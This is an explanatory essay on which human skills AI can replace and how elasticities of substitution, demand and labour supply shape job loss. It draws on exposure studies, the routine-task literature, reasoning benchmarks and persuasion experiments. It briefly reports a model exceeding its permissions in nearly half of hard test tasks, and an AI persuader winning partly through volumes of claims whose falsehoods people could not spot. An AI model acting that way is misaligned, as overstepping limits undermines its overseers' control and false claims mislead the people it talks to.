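# Which human skills AI can replace, and how elasticities of substitution, demand and labour supply decide who loses work

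## Jobs, tasks and the three elasticities

Automation is using machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do. For most of the past two centuries it relied on engines, farm and factory machinery, and later computers that followed fixed instructions. Artificial intelligence (AI) has extended it to writing, programming, analysis and conversation, and has revived an old worry that machines will leave large numbers of people without work. That worry led English textile workers known as the Luddites to smash machinery in the early nineteenth century, and in 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission to study the problem.

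Whether AI will take people's jobs depends on two separate questions. The first is which work machines can do well and cheaply enough to be worth using. A common view is that they will replace routine mental work first, and that general intelligence, skill with people and some physical skills will take longer to replace. The second is how firms, customers and workers respond once a machine does the work. Economists describe these responses with numbers called elasticities. Even a confident answer to the first question does not settle the second.

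### Tasks, jobs and displacement

A task is one activity within production, such as reading a scan or calming a customer. A job is a bundle of tasks. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database lists the tasks in each occupation; the edition that researchers used in 2023 held 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. The same task can involve different work in different jobs. Casino cashiers and online merchants both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but the cashier does it face to face, with cash, and the merchant does it entirely on a computer.

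Displacement happens when a machine takes over a task that people did for pay, which doesn't always eliminate the job. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (Alex Imas and a co-author, 2026) gives the example of a project manager who hands time sheets and slide-making to AI and spends the freed hours on better ideas. If a machine takes over one of a job's twenty tasks, the employer still needs somebody for the other nineteen, but a job with only one task disappears when a machine takes over that task.

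Jobs can also disappear when machines do only part of each one. Suppose ten bookkeepers each spend half the week entering data, and software takes over the data entry. The firm can now handle its old volume of work with five bookkeepers, or keep all ten and handle twice as much, and the software alone doesn't determine which it will do.

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10 percent. The economist Joshua Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that a law firm in that position might improve its service and win more clients, or might need fewer lawyers. If a case that took ten hours now takes one, and lawyers give each case no extra attention, the firm needs ten times as many cases to keep every lawyer busy.

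"Job loss" can mean a loss in an occupation, in an industry or in the whole economy, and arguments about AI often confuse the three. David Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) gives American evidence on each. Among occupations, blacksmiths and stable hands saw demand for their work fall sharply once cars were mass-produced. Among industries, agriculture fell from 41 percent of the US workforce in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000, mostly because of new technology. In the economy as a whole, the share of the population in paid work rose over the same century. In the words of Johnson's commission, "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Even when total employment holds steady, a displaced farmhand may never find work that pays as well, and Autor adds that no economic law guarantees every adult a living.

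### Exposure

Researchers score occupations for exposure, meaning the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up or do. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. *GPTs are GPTs* counts a task as exposed if a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), or software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half without lowering quality. Quality is considered equal if whoever receives the output would not notice or care that AI had helped.

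Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 then classified each task as not exposed, directly exposed if the chatbot alone would halve the time it takes, or software-dependent if that saving would require additional software built around the model. The main score gives a directly exposed task a weight of one and a software-dependent task a weight of one half. A job with ten equally important tasks, two directly exposed and four software-dependent, therefore scores (2 + 4 × ½) ÷ 10, or 40 percent.

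On this measure, about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations with half or more exposed. The second figure depends a good deal on the half weight. Eloundou and colleagues found that just 3 percent of workers had more than half their tasks exposed when they used the human ratings and counted only what a language model could do alone. Giving full credit for software that developers might build raised the figure to as much as 49 percent. The later journal version of *GPTs are GPTs* gives a similar range, from 1.8 percent of jobs to just over 46 percent.

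No measurement can show which end of that span is right. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven newer AI models rate 18,796 O\*NET tasks, then varied how much weight their index gave to software that does not yet exist. That choice alone determined whether the index counted more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores did.

### Why people mistake exposure for a forecast

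Many readers take "80 percent exposed" to mean that 80 percent of a job will vanish. Imas and his co-author give the example of a weekend project by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that ranked occupations by exposure. It spread across social media as a prediction of mass job loss, although Karpathy's site had warned against that reading. He then explained that the ranking was a quick AI-generated estimate of how digital each job is.

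The 2023 definition does not support such a reading, because it concerns the time a worker saves, and a worker still does the task when it takes half as long. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that their measure does not distinguish AI that assists workers from AI that displaces them, and they did not predict how fast firms would adopt AI.

Adoption has trailed far behind. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic compared the 2023 scores with records of how people use the company's Claude models. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in principle speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude usage covered only 33 percent as of March 2026. The true gap is smaller, because the comparison leaves out work people do with other companies' models. But some of it reflects obstacles such as legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result. For example,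 authorising a drug refill counts as fully exposed in the 2023 scores, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no record of Claude doing it.

Averaging task scores into an occupational score also treats each task as contributing separately to the job, and *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reviews the objection that many jobs do not work that way. Two occupations with the same average can fare quite differently if one contains a bottleneck task, one that people still do and that limits the output or quality of the whole job.

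The scores also go out of date. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, point out that policy analysts still rely on ratings tied to the AI of early 2023, although the technology has advanced a long way since. They cite a replication in which three newer models applied the original rubric and average exposure diverged by a factor of 3.6. Some of that gap may reflect real progress in AI, but some comes from the choice of model to do the rating, and the replication cannot cleanly separate the two.

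Massenkoff and McCrory tested how well exposure predicts job growth by comparing it with the US government's employment projections to 2034. The 2023 scores alone had no correlation with projected growth. Their own measure, which counts only tasks with substantial real AI usage, did slightly better, with projected growth 0.6 points lower for every 10 percentage points of extra coverage. This is a weak test, since the projections are forecasts too. They also recall that a prominent estimate once classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to moving abroad, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate.

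Exposure scores still have some value. Lund and colleagues report a 2025 study by Frank and colleagues, which found that single exposure measures predicted unemployment risk poorly but that a combination of five explained about 30 percent of its variation across occupations. Gans seems right that researchers can use exposure scores to decide where to look, but that a forecast also requires analysing how people respond.

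### Elasticity

An elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to a change in another, with both changes in percentages. Eliana Eitches and Vera Crain, writing in 2016 for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, tracked what American households spent on petrol. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, the price implied by their figures fell by more than a third, from about $3.80 a gallon to about $2.40, yet the average household's purchases rose only from 205 gallons to 209. However, national averages like these understate the response, and a recession was under way at the time. The Dallas Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, reviews newer studies that follow individual drivers. One of them, from Japan, estimated an elasticity of 0.37, close to recent US estimates. At that elasticity, drivers buy about 3.7 percent more petrol when it becomes 10 percent cheaper.

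Economists call demand inelastic when this number is below 1, as it is for petrol, and elastic when it is above 1. (They often write it with a minus sign, because price and quantity move in opposite directions.)

Three elasticities matter most for automation. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of machines to workers when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is 2 and machines become 10 percent cheaper relative to workers, firms use roughly 20 percent more machines per worker. If σ is 0.5, they use only about 5 percent more.

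The price elasticity of demand (ε) is the percentage rise in the quantity customers buy when the price falls by 1 percent. It determines whether the ten bookkeepers find enough new clients once bookkeeping gets cheaper. The income elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when their income rises by 1 percent. It matters because automation can raise customers' incomes as well as lower prices.

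The labour supply elasticity is the percentage change in the amount of work people offer, to one occupation or to the whole economy, when pay changes by 1 percent. It tends to be high for an occupation that outsiders can enter after a week's training and low for one that requires ten years of training.

### Which workers gain

In his 2015 essay, Autor set out three factors that decide whether workers benefit from automation, and they correspond closely to these elasticities. He was arguing against commentators who, in his view, saw the jobs machines replace but overlooked the work machines make more valuable.

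How a machine affects a worker depends largely on whether the worker's tasks compete with it or complement it. A complement is an input that becomes more valuable when another input gets cheaper or better. In Autor's example, a construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally earn less as excavators spread. A colleague who can drive one moves far more earth in a day, and the skill of driving becomes worth more. Both hold the same job title, so an occupational average would hide the difference between them.

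The driver's gain then depends on how easily other people can take up the same work. If many workers elsewhere can already drive an excavator, or can learn quickly, they will enter the trade and hold wages down. Autor thought this would seldom wipe out the whole gain, though he cited US real-estate brokers as a case where it did.

The effect on jobs also depends on demand. The industry may need more drivers if cheaper digging leads developers to start projects they would otherwise have shelved, but fewer if they order the same number of foundations. Autor combines this response to price with the response to income. Households spent a shrinking share of their income on food as farming grew more productive, but a growing share on health care as its technology improved. Even where demand for one product is weak, customers can spend the money they save on restaurant meals, haircuts or fitness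 classes, which supports jobs unrelated to the original machine.

When Autor wrote, computers mainly handled tasks that programmers could write as explicit rules, and he expected judgment and common sense to resist automation for a long time. AI has since weakened that expectation. His three factors still apply because they do not depend on which tasks machines are good at. A more capable machine puts more workers in the position of the man with the shovel, but the questions about entry and demand remain.

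A machine's capabilities determine which tasks it can take over and at what cost. The elasticities then determine the effects, including how many workers an occupation still needs and what it pays them.

*The AI jobs transition framework*, an OpenAI report (Richmond, 2026), combines three measures for 921 US occupations: exposure to AI, how far the work still needs a person for legal, relational or physical reasons, and how demand would respond to lower prices. It places 18 percent of jobs at relatively high short-term risk of automation. Another 24 percent are in occupations likely to reorganise, perhaps with fewer workers, 12 percent are in occupations that could grow because of AI, and 46 percent face less immediate change. Richmond says explicitly that these shares show where pressure may appear first and are not forecasts of job loss. The demand figures are rough, since they are GPT-5.4's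 guesses about how buyers would react to a 10 percent price cut over two to three years.

Even so, the estimated demand response had almost no correlation with exposure. If that holds up, a ranking of occupations by what AI can do is almost no help in predicting whether customers will buy more when the work gets cheaper. Richmond gives the example of lawyers. Even if the law still requires a human lawyer, employment can fall if each lawyer handles many more cases and lower fees bring in too few new clients.

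## Mental work: routine tasks, judgment and general intelligence

### Why computers took routine work first

Computers did payroll and filing decades before they could hold a conversation. The usual explanation comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which defines a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Such a task can be hard for a person. Working out the pay of 50,000 employees is routine because a programmer can write down every step in advance. Reading a scrawled cheque was not routine in 2003, although most adults could do it easily.

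Their earliest example of a rule-following machine is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. One surviving woven portrait of its inventor took more than 10,000 cards. Later computers were vastly faster but still did only what their stored instructions specified.

Autor and his co-authors also separated mental from manual tasks, which gives four groups. They expected computers to affect each one differently.

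| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Bookkeeping, sorting records, connecting telephone calls. Computers replace workers. | Managing a team, arguing a legal case, forming a hypothesis. Computers make workers more productive. |
| Manual | Watching the temperature on a steel line, fitting windscreens in a factory. Machines replace workers. | Driving through city traffic, cleaning hotel rooms. Computers change little. |

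Programmers made little progress on the non-routine tasks because people cannot state the rules they follow in doing them. Economists call this kind of know-how tacit knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and Autor later named the problem Polanyi's paradox. For example, a hotel cleaner throws away a drinks can left on the floor but puts a perfume bottle back on the shelf. Few cleaners could write a rule that covers everything a guest might drop.

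Falling prices then turned a technical possibility into lost jobs. In the 2003 model a firm's output is

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where R is routine work that people do, C is routine work that computers do, N is non-routine work, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much non-routine work counts. R and C simply add together, so a firm can swap one for the other, and a clerk's pay for a given amount of routine work cannot stay above the cost of having a computer do it. That cost collapsed. Autor's 2015 essay cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that a standard set of computations became at least 1.7 trillion times cheaper after the era of hand calculation, mostly since 1980. N multiplies the rest of the formula, so the same price fall made managers and analysts more productive.

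To test the model, Autor, Levy and Murnane matched US government descriptions of what each occupation involves to census and survey records for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, American jobs involved less and less routine work and more analysis and dealing with people. The shift was largest in the industries that took up computers fastest. Those industries showed no such pattern in the 1960s, so the shift probably wasn't the continuation of an older trend. It also appeared among workers with the same level of schooling, so it wasn't just a by-product of more people going to college. The evidence is still a correlation, because nobody can observe how American jobs would have changed if computers had stayed expensive.

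### The hollowing out of middle-paid jobs

Routine tasks were concentrated in the middle of the pay scale, in the work of clerks, bookkeepers and machine operators. Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs, which Autor's 2015 essay groups as middle-skill work, fell from 60 percent of US employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. Over the same years employment grew among managers and professionals at the top of the pay scale, and in cleaning, food service and personal care at the bottom. Economists call this job polarization. It happened in Europe too. Between 1993 and 2010 the share of employment in middle-paid occupations fell in all 16 European countries that one study covered, by about 5 percentage points in Portugal and about 15 in Ireland.

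Low-paid service jobs multiplied, but their pay did not rise for long, probably partly because people who lost office and factory work moved into them. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that automation of routine work explains 50 to 70 percent of the growth in US earnings inequality between demographic groups from 1980 to 2016, according to Autor's *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (2022). Chinese imports, weaker unions and a falling real minimum wage also hurt many of the same workers, and Autor has warned against naming any single cause.

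Autor's 2015 essay reported that the jobs losing employment share reached up to about the 45th percentile of the pay ranking in the 1980s and past the 75th after 2000, a change that looks more important now than it did then. It could have meant that software had begun to replace professionals. Autor doubted this because business investment in computers and software had fallen back to its 1995 share of the economy, and he would have expected a surge if firms were replacing expensive staff with machines.

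### Systems that learn from examples

The 2003 argument depended on how people programmed computers at the time, as the paper acknowledged. It noted that pattern-recognising software, such as neural networks, had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

Machine learning removes the need for explicit rules. Autor's example is teaching a computer to recognise a chair. A programmer who requires four legs and a back will exclude stools and rocking chairs, but one who drops those requirements will include small tables. With machine learning, engineers instead give the system many labelled pictures, and it adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels. It can then classify pictures it has never seen. Language models learn in a similar way, by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, with further training that rewards better answers. They can write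 persuasive paragraphs even though nobody has written down the rules for doing so.

The know-how stays tacit, though, and nobody can read the definition of a chair out of the trained system. Autor calls this reversal "Polanyi's revenge". An accountant can check ordinary payroll software line by line, but someone deciding whether to trust a language model's legal memo mostly has to check the memo itself.

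After this change, machines may be able to do a task even if nobody can spell out its rules. By 2022 Autor found it harder to say what AI could not do than what it could.

### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks

In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were exposed to advances in machine learning and robotics, a figure that newspapers repeated for years. They wrote that, given enough data, it was already technically possible to automate almost any task outside three engineering bottlenecks, meaning abilities that engineers could not yet reproduce: perception and manipulation in cluttered places, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. On that basis they rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as low-risk, and telemarketers and fashion models as high-risk.

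Ten years later, after the release of GPT-4, Frey and Osborne revisited their forecast in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They conceded that if people can do a task remotely, a machine may be able to do it too. That includes many conversations they had once considered safe from automation. They thought AI could also do creative work that recombines existing ideas. It might write another Batman plot, they said, but not Ingmar Bergman's film *The Seventh Seal*. They doubted that any prompt would have produced Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, the urinal he exhibited as art, because nobody could have described the result in advance.

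They also predicted that progress would slow. They argued that developers had already used much of the available text, and that it was unclear who would pay for much larger models when GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. They thought such systems might not become much more capable than those of 2023. They expected language models to compete with people of average talent but not with the best, unless researchers made major breakthroughs.

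That forecast failed on mental work within three years. Frey and Osborne could reply that some of the training methods developed since then count as the breakthroughs they allowed for. That may be fair, but it would be little help to someone who chose a career in 2023 because of the forecast. Their claims about physical work and meeting in person have to be judged on different evidence.

### Do machines lack general intelligence?

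General intelligence is the ability to reason about many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Some people argue that it protects workers from automation because machines lack it and so cannot do work that takes judgment. Others argue that it protects workers by letting them learn new work whenever a machine takes over the old.

In 2022, Autor expected people to keep their advantage over machines in creativity, judgment, forming hypotheses and analysing causes. He based this on the stated assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not arrive for some decades, if at all.

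In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it probably marked the beginning of AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). It did not show at the launch that Astra meets that standard. The news site EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of AI on real work products from dozens of occupations.

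The evidence is much stronger for difficult reasoning. Astra scored about 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5 percent. AI has also solved problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

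Mathematics might be a special case, since a proof is either right or wrong. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested something closer to professional judgment, deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. They wrote eight new AI research problems and kept them off the internet. The model under test proposed experiments and a separate coding model, the same for all participants, ran them, so programming skill did not count. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip. Twenty-four human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, faced the same conditions and could not use AI to design or interpret their experiments. At least two experts tried each problem, and only the best human attempt counted.

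Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as those best attempts, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only eight problems, but even the low end of the 95 percent interval (1.15 to 4.37) puts the model ahead. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, ignoring how much computing they took, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no recent acceleration.

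In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised Claude's work.

These results make it hard to argue that machines cannot reason through new problems, form hypotheses or learn from experiments. But each test used a problem that someone had already chosen and had a reliable way to mark the answer. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately designed their tasks to be easy to verify, with quick feedback. Their definition of good research taste includes choosing problems worth solving, but they did not test that part. Frey and Osborne's 2023 observation that AI does best where people know what they want to optimise has held up better than their forecast.

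### What still needs people

Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his staff of about 35 did. As a junior staffer in the 1990s, he tracked data, wrote short memos and helped with forecasts and speeches. He thinks AI directed by senior people could do 95 percent of that job. The other 5 percent included errands such as fetching a new tie for his boss, Joseph Stiglitz.

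Furman does not think AI could have replaced him as chair, because the chair spends the day briefing the president, testifying to Congress and talking to academics. He says this has nothing to do with being cleverer than his staff. Junior staff, and some economists with decades of experience, mostly analyse and write at a computer and email the result to someone. He thinks that junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office that hires similar people, run meetings and build coalitions, and so may be safer than senior economists at his own office. An exposure score for "economist" would not reflect these differences in the work.

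This is the judgment of one experienced manager, Furman, and nobody has tried running the council that way. Many of his friends and former colleagues disliked an earlier version of the claim. But he knows what the work involved, and he has built a program that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours. He also distinguishes reproducing the council's past work from deciding what it should do next. A council that kept all 35 people and gave them AI might do far more.

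Somebody also has to choose the goals. An AI can suggest twenty topics for a report, but whether a government should work on competition policy or Medicare depends on what elected officials want, and a more capable AI would not change that. This keeps a role for people but may not keep many jobs, since a few people can set the direction for a great deal of work.

More workers could end up judging results. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) sorts O\*NET tasks by whether a worker produces a first version of something (execution) or decides whether it is good enough (evaluation). Gan assumes that some of the checking stays with people however capable AI becomes, because they cannot fully hand over certification, legal liability and responsibility for a verdict. Suppose half the checking stays human, and AI cuts the human labour needed for execution by 10 percent. A job that is 60 percent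 execution then needs 7.5 percent less labour for the same output, and a job that is 40 percent execution needs 5.7 percent less.

AI can also produce work faster than people can check it. In another of Gan's examples, software can check 20 percent of the output and reviewers have time for half of the rest, so 60 percent gets checked. If AI doubles the output and the number of reviewers stays the same, the share checked falls to 40 percent. Something like this may be happening at ICLR, a large AI research conference. It has maintained about four reviews per paper since 2021 as submissions grew, but since 2022 the reviews have become shorter and the reviewers less confident.

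The value of human review depends on the reviewer. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides (Autor, 2026), includes a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which 453 professionals did short writing tasks, some with ChatGPT. Those with it took 17 minutes instead of 27 and got better grades. A third of them handed in the first draft unchanged, and most of the others edited it only briefly. On these short tasks, ordinary professionals' editing of even an early chatbot's work added nothing that the graders could detect. A specialist who reviews a drug trial or a bridge design may add a great deal, but having a job as a reviewer does not in itself give much protection.

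A large body of research suggests that people are unreliable at complicated decisions. Autor points out in a 2022 review that this weakens the common view that people handle unusual cases better than machines because they understand the context. Still, machines can fail in ways that surprise the people who depend on them. Frey and Osborne describe how, in 2023, an amateur Go player convincingly beat a program of the kind that had defeated the world's best players. He used tactics that another computer had helped to find and that had not come up in the program's training.

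Current systems still make mistakes on ordinary office work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. When OpenAI tested the models on very hard or impossible tasks, without the safeguards on its public products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none. The need for close supervision can evidently change a lot from one model to the next, so jobs that consist of such supervision may not last.

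A model cannot lose a professional licence or pay damages, so a person or a company has to answer for its errors. A person therefore still has to sign the audit or the diagnosis, but this does not determine how many people work on it. Institutions can also reorganise the work so that the human step is no longer needed. Frey and Osborne give the example of lamplighters, who carried ladders and torches from one street lamp to the next. Electric lamps replaced them without any machine that copied their movements. The first electric lamps each had a switch, which made the job so easy that children could do it, and before long engineers controlled whole districts from substations.

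People learn to judge work largely by doing it. Furman credits his junior job, which he thinks AI could now mostly do, with making him who he is. Autor asks in his slides whether people can acquire judgment without the grunt work. In Gan's model, a fall in junior hiring causes a shortage of senior evaluators only years later, when the missing recruits would have reached seniority. Too little time has passed for anyone to test this.

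### Can displaced people keep moving to new work?

The other defence, that people can use their general intelligence to move to new work, has a good record. Autor's 2022 review cites an estimate that more than 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960 as engines replaced them. Acemoglu and Restrepo have argued that people avoided a similar decline because, unlike horses, they could take up new and more complicated tasks.

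That explanation depends on people learning new things better than machines do. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on that knowledge. If machines overtake people in fluid intelligence and cost less to run, they will learn each new task sooner than a person can. New kinds of work will then be automated almost as soon as they appear, and displaced workers will have no new mental work to move into.

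People would always be first to do new tasks if AI needed many examples to learn, since a new task has none. The closest thing to a test of whether it does is ARC-AGI-3, which presents unfamiliar puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Its operator, the ARC Prize Foundation, recorded a score of 62.7 percent for Astra with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9 percent with an adapter for the model's provider. It is unclear how much the adapter contributed to the higher score, but even the lower one is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines can only repeat what they have seen. A head start also has to be long enough to be useful. If AI takes six months to master a new kind of work, someone who needs a year of training for it gains nothing by starting first.

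Economists often reply with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by specialising even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a computer can produce 100 reports or 1,000 translations, and a person can produce one report or two translations. The computer gives up ten translations for each report it writes, and the person gives up only two. So the person should write reports, and by the same reasoning there is always some work worth giving to people.

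The principle is correct, but it implies only that people will have work, not that they will earn a decent wage. The person's report saves a hundredth of an hour of computing, or 36 seconds. If computing costs $10 an hour, nobody will pay more than 10 cents for that hour of human work. In his slides, Autor likewise argues that when machines can do every task, a person's work is worth only the computing it saves. Comparative advantage protects living standards only while computing is scarce enough to be expensive.

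In 2022 Autor gave a broader reply. He could not foresee the end of demand for human labour, because new technology and rising wealth have always created a need for new human skills. That pattern is strong, but it comes from machines that could not learn new jobs by themselves. Autor also thought AI's rapid development might make the disruption unusually severe.

The fluid-intelligence argument is sound, but only for work that people are paid to do because they can reason and learn. Customers may want a person for other reasons, and some jobs require a body. The ten people Furman would keep are there largely to sit in meetings, persuade officials and answer questions from Congress, and a machine that reasons better than they do would not necessarily be accepted in their place.

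## Interpersonal skills: ability and the wish for a human provider

Persuading officials and calming customers could remain human work, either because machines are worse at it or because customers want a person even when a machine does it just as well. Better models can close a gap in ability, but they do much less to change a parent's wish for a person to look after her baby.

### Why social skills became valuable

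In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), the economist David Deming argues that social skills are valuable because they help teams work together with less waste. Colleagues gain by specialising and trading tasks, but explaining a job, waiting for it and sorting out misunderstandings take time. Deming models this as a loss on every trade. Each worker has a social-skill score between 0 and 1, and the share of traded work that is not lost is the product of the two workers' scores.

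Suppose an engineer can write four pages of technical specification or one page of advertising in an hour, and a marketer can do the reverse. If both score 0.9 for interpersonal skills, they keep 81 percent of the value of what they trade. An engineer who trades an hour's work for four pages of advertising gets the equivalent of 3.2 pages, instead of the one they could have written in that hour. If both score 0.45, they keep only 20 percent, so the same trade yields 0.8 pages and each does better working alone.

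American employment changed as this model implies. Between 1980 and 2012, the share of the US workforce in jobs that require a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points, while the share in jobs that require a lot of mathematics but little social interaction fell by 3.3 points. Employment and pay grew especially fast in jobs that require both mathematics and social interaction. Deming also compared two generations of young workers and found that the labour-market return to social skills was much greater in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s.

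These findings predate chatbots, but in the model AI could make social skills less valuable even if it had none itself. If software can write the advertising, the engineer has less reason to trade with the marketer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested something close to this in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Pairs did better than individuals when neither had AI, but individuals with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. Without AI, research staff leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but with AI this difference largely disappeared. Pairs with AI still produced more of the very best proposals than individuals with AI. The exercise lasted one day, however, and much of the coordination in a real firm happens over months.

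### Persuasion

AI has out-persuaded skilled human persuaders in direct contests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The table gives the average shift in opinion beyond that of people who chatted about something unrelated.

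| Persuader | Preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 8 further hours with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 |
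| AI | Instructions to lead with information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Even so, no individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

The canvassers in the fourth experiment had an advantage because their firm had already raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, the charity they were raising money for. Participants could give it any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

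Speed explains much of the AI's lead in the policy debates. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, it tied with the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

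So the AI may have won partly through the large amount of information it gave, which has little to do with Deming's social skills. But an employer has no reason to slow the software down, and a tie with coached champions at human speed is already a high standard.

The result covers written conversations between strangers. A salesperson who has known a client for ten years, or a barrister in front of a jury, has advantages that Hackenburg and colleagues did not test. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the opinion shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading matters much more to a campaign that needs people to stay convinced than to a fundraiser who wants one gift today.

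### Empathy, therapy, teaching and customer service

Participants in the donation experiment also rated the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. Other trials have found AI effective in work that depends on a relationship, though few compared it with a good human professional.

In a 2025 trial of a therapy chatbot called Therabot, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to either four weeks with the chatbot or a waiting list. Depressive symptoms fell by about half on average among the depressed patients who used it. The chatbot did better than no treatment, which is the alternative for many people who cannot get a therapist, but the trial did not compare it with a therapist.

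*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 194 Harvard physics students took one lesson in a well-run interactive class and another at home with an AI tutor that their instructors had carefully prepared. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and reported feeling more motivated. Two lessons with Harvard undergraduates are weak evidence of how well an AI tutor would teach a class of eight-year-olds for a year.

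People still do some customer service better than AI. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* describes a leading Chinese firm that has used its own specialised AI model for two years. The firm still depends on human agents to notice what customers don't say outright and to prevent exchanges that could end up on social media. A manager there said that passing customers back and forth between AI and people would cost too much. This is one firm's account, and a better model could reduce its need for human agents.

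People may respond differently to a human and an AI of equal ability. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people AI-written replies to their emotional troubles and labelled some as human. Participants found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive. Skill cannot explain the difference, because an AI wrote all the replies.

### Why customers might want a person

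Some services work because a person is watching. Understanding AI's *Seven big advantages human workers have over AI* (2024) gives the example of a personal trainer, whose exercise advice is available more cheaply in an app. The client pays partly for someone who will be disappointed if they skip the session. A shop assistant deters theft even where the employer forbids staff to confront thieves, because most people are ashamed to steal in front of someone. A defendant may also confide more readily in a lawyer who owes them loyalty than in a chatbot that a company owns and can alter.

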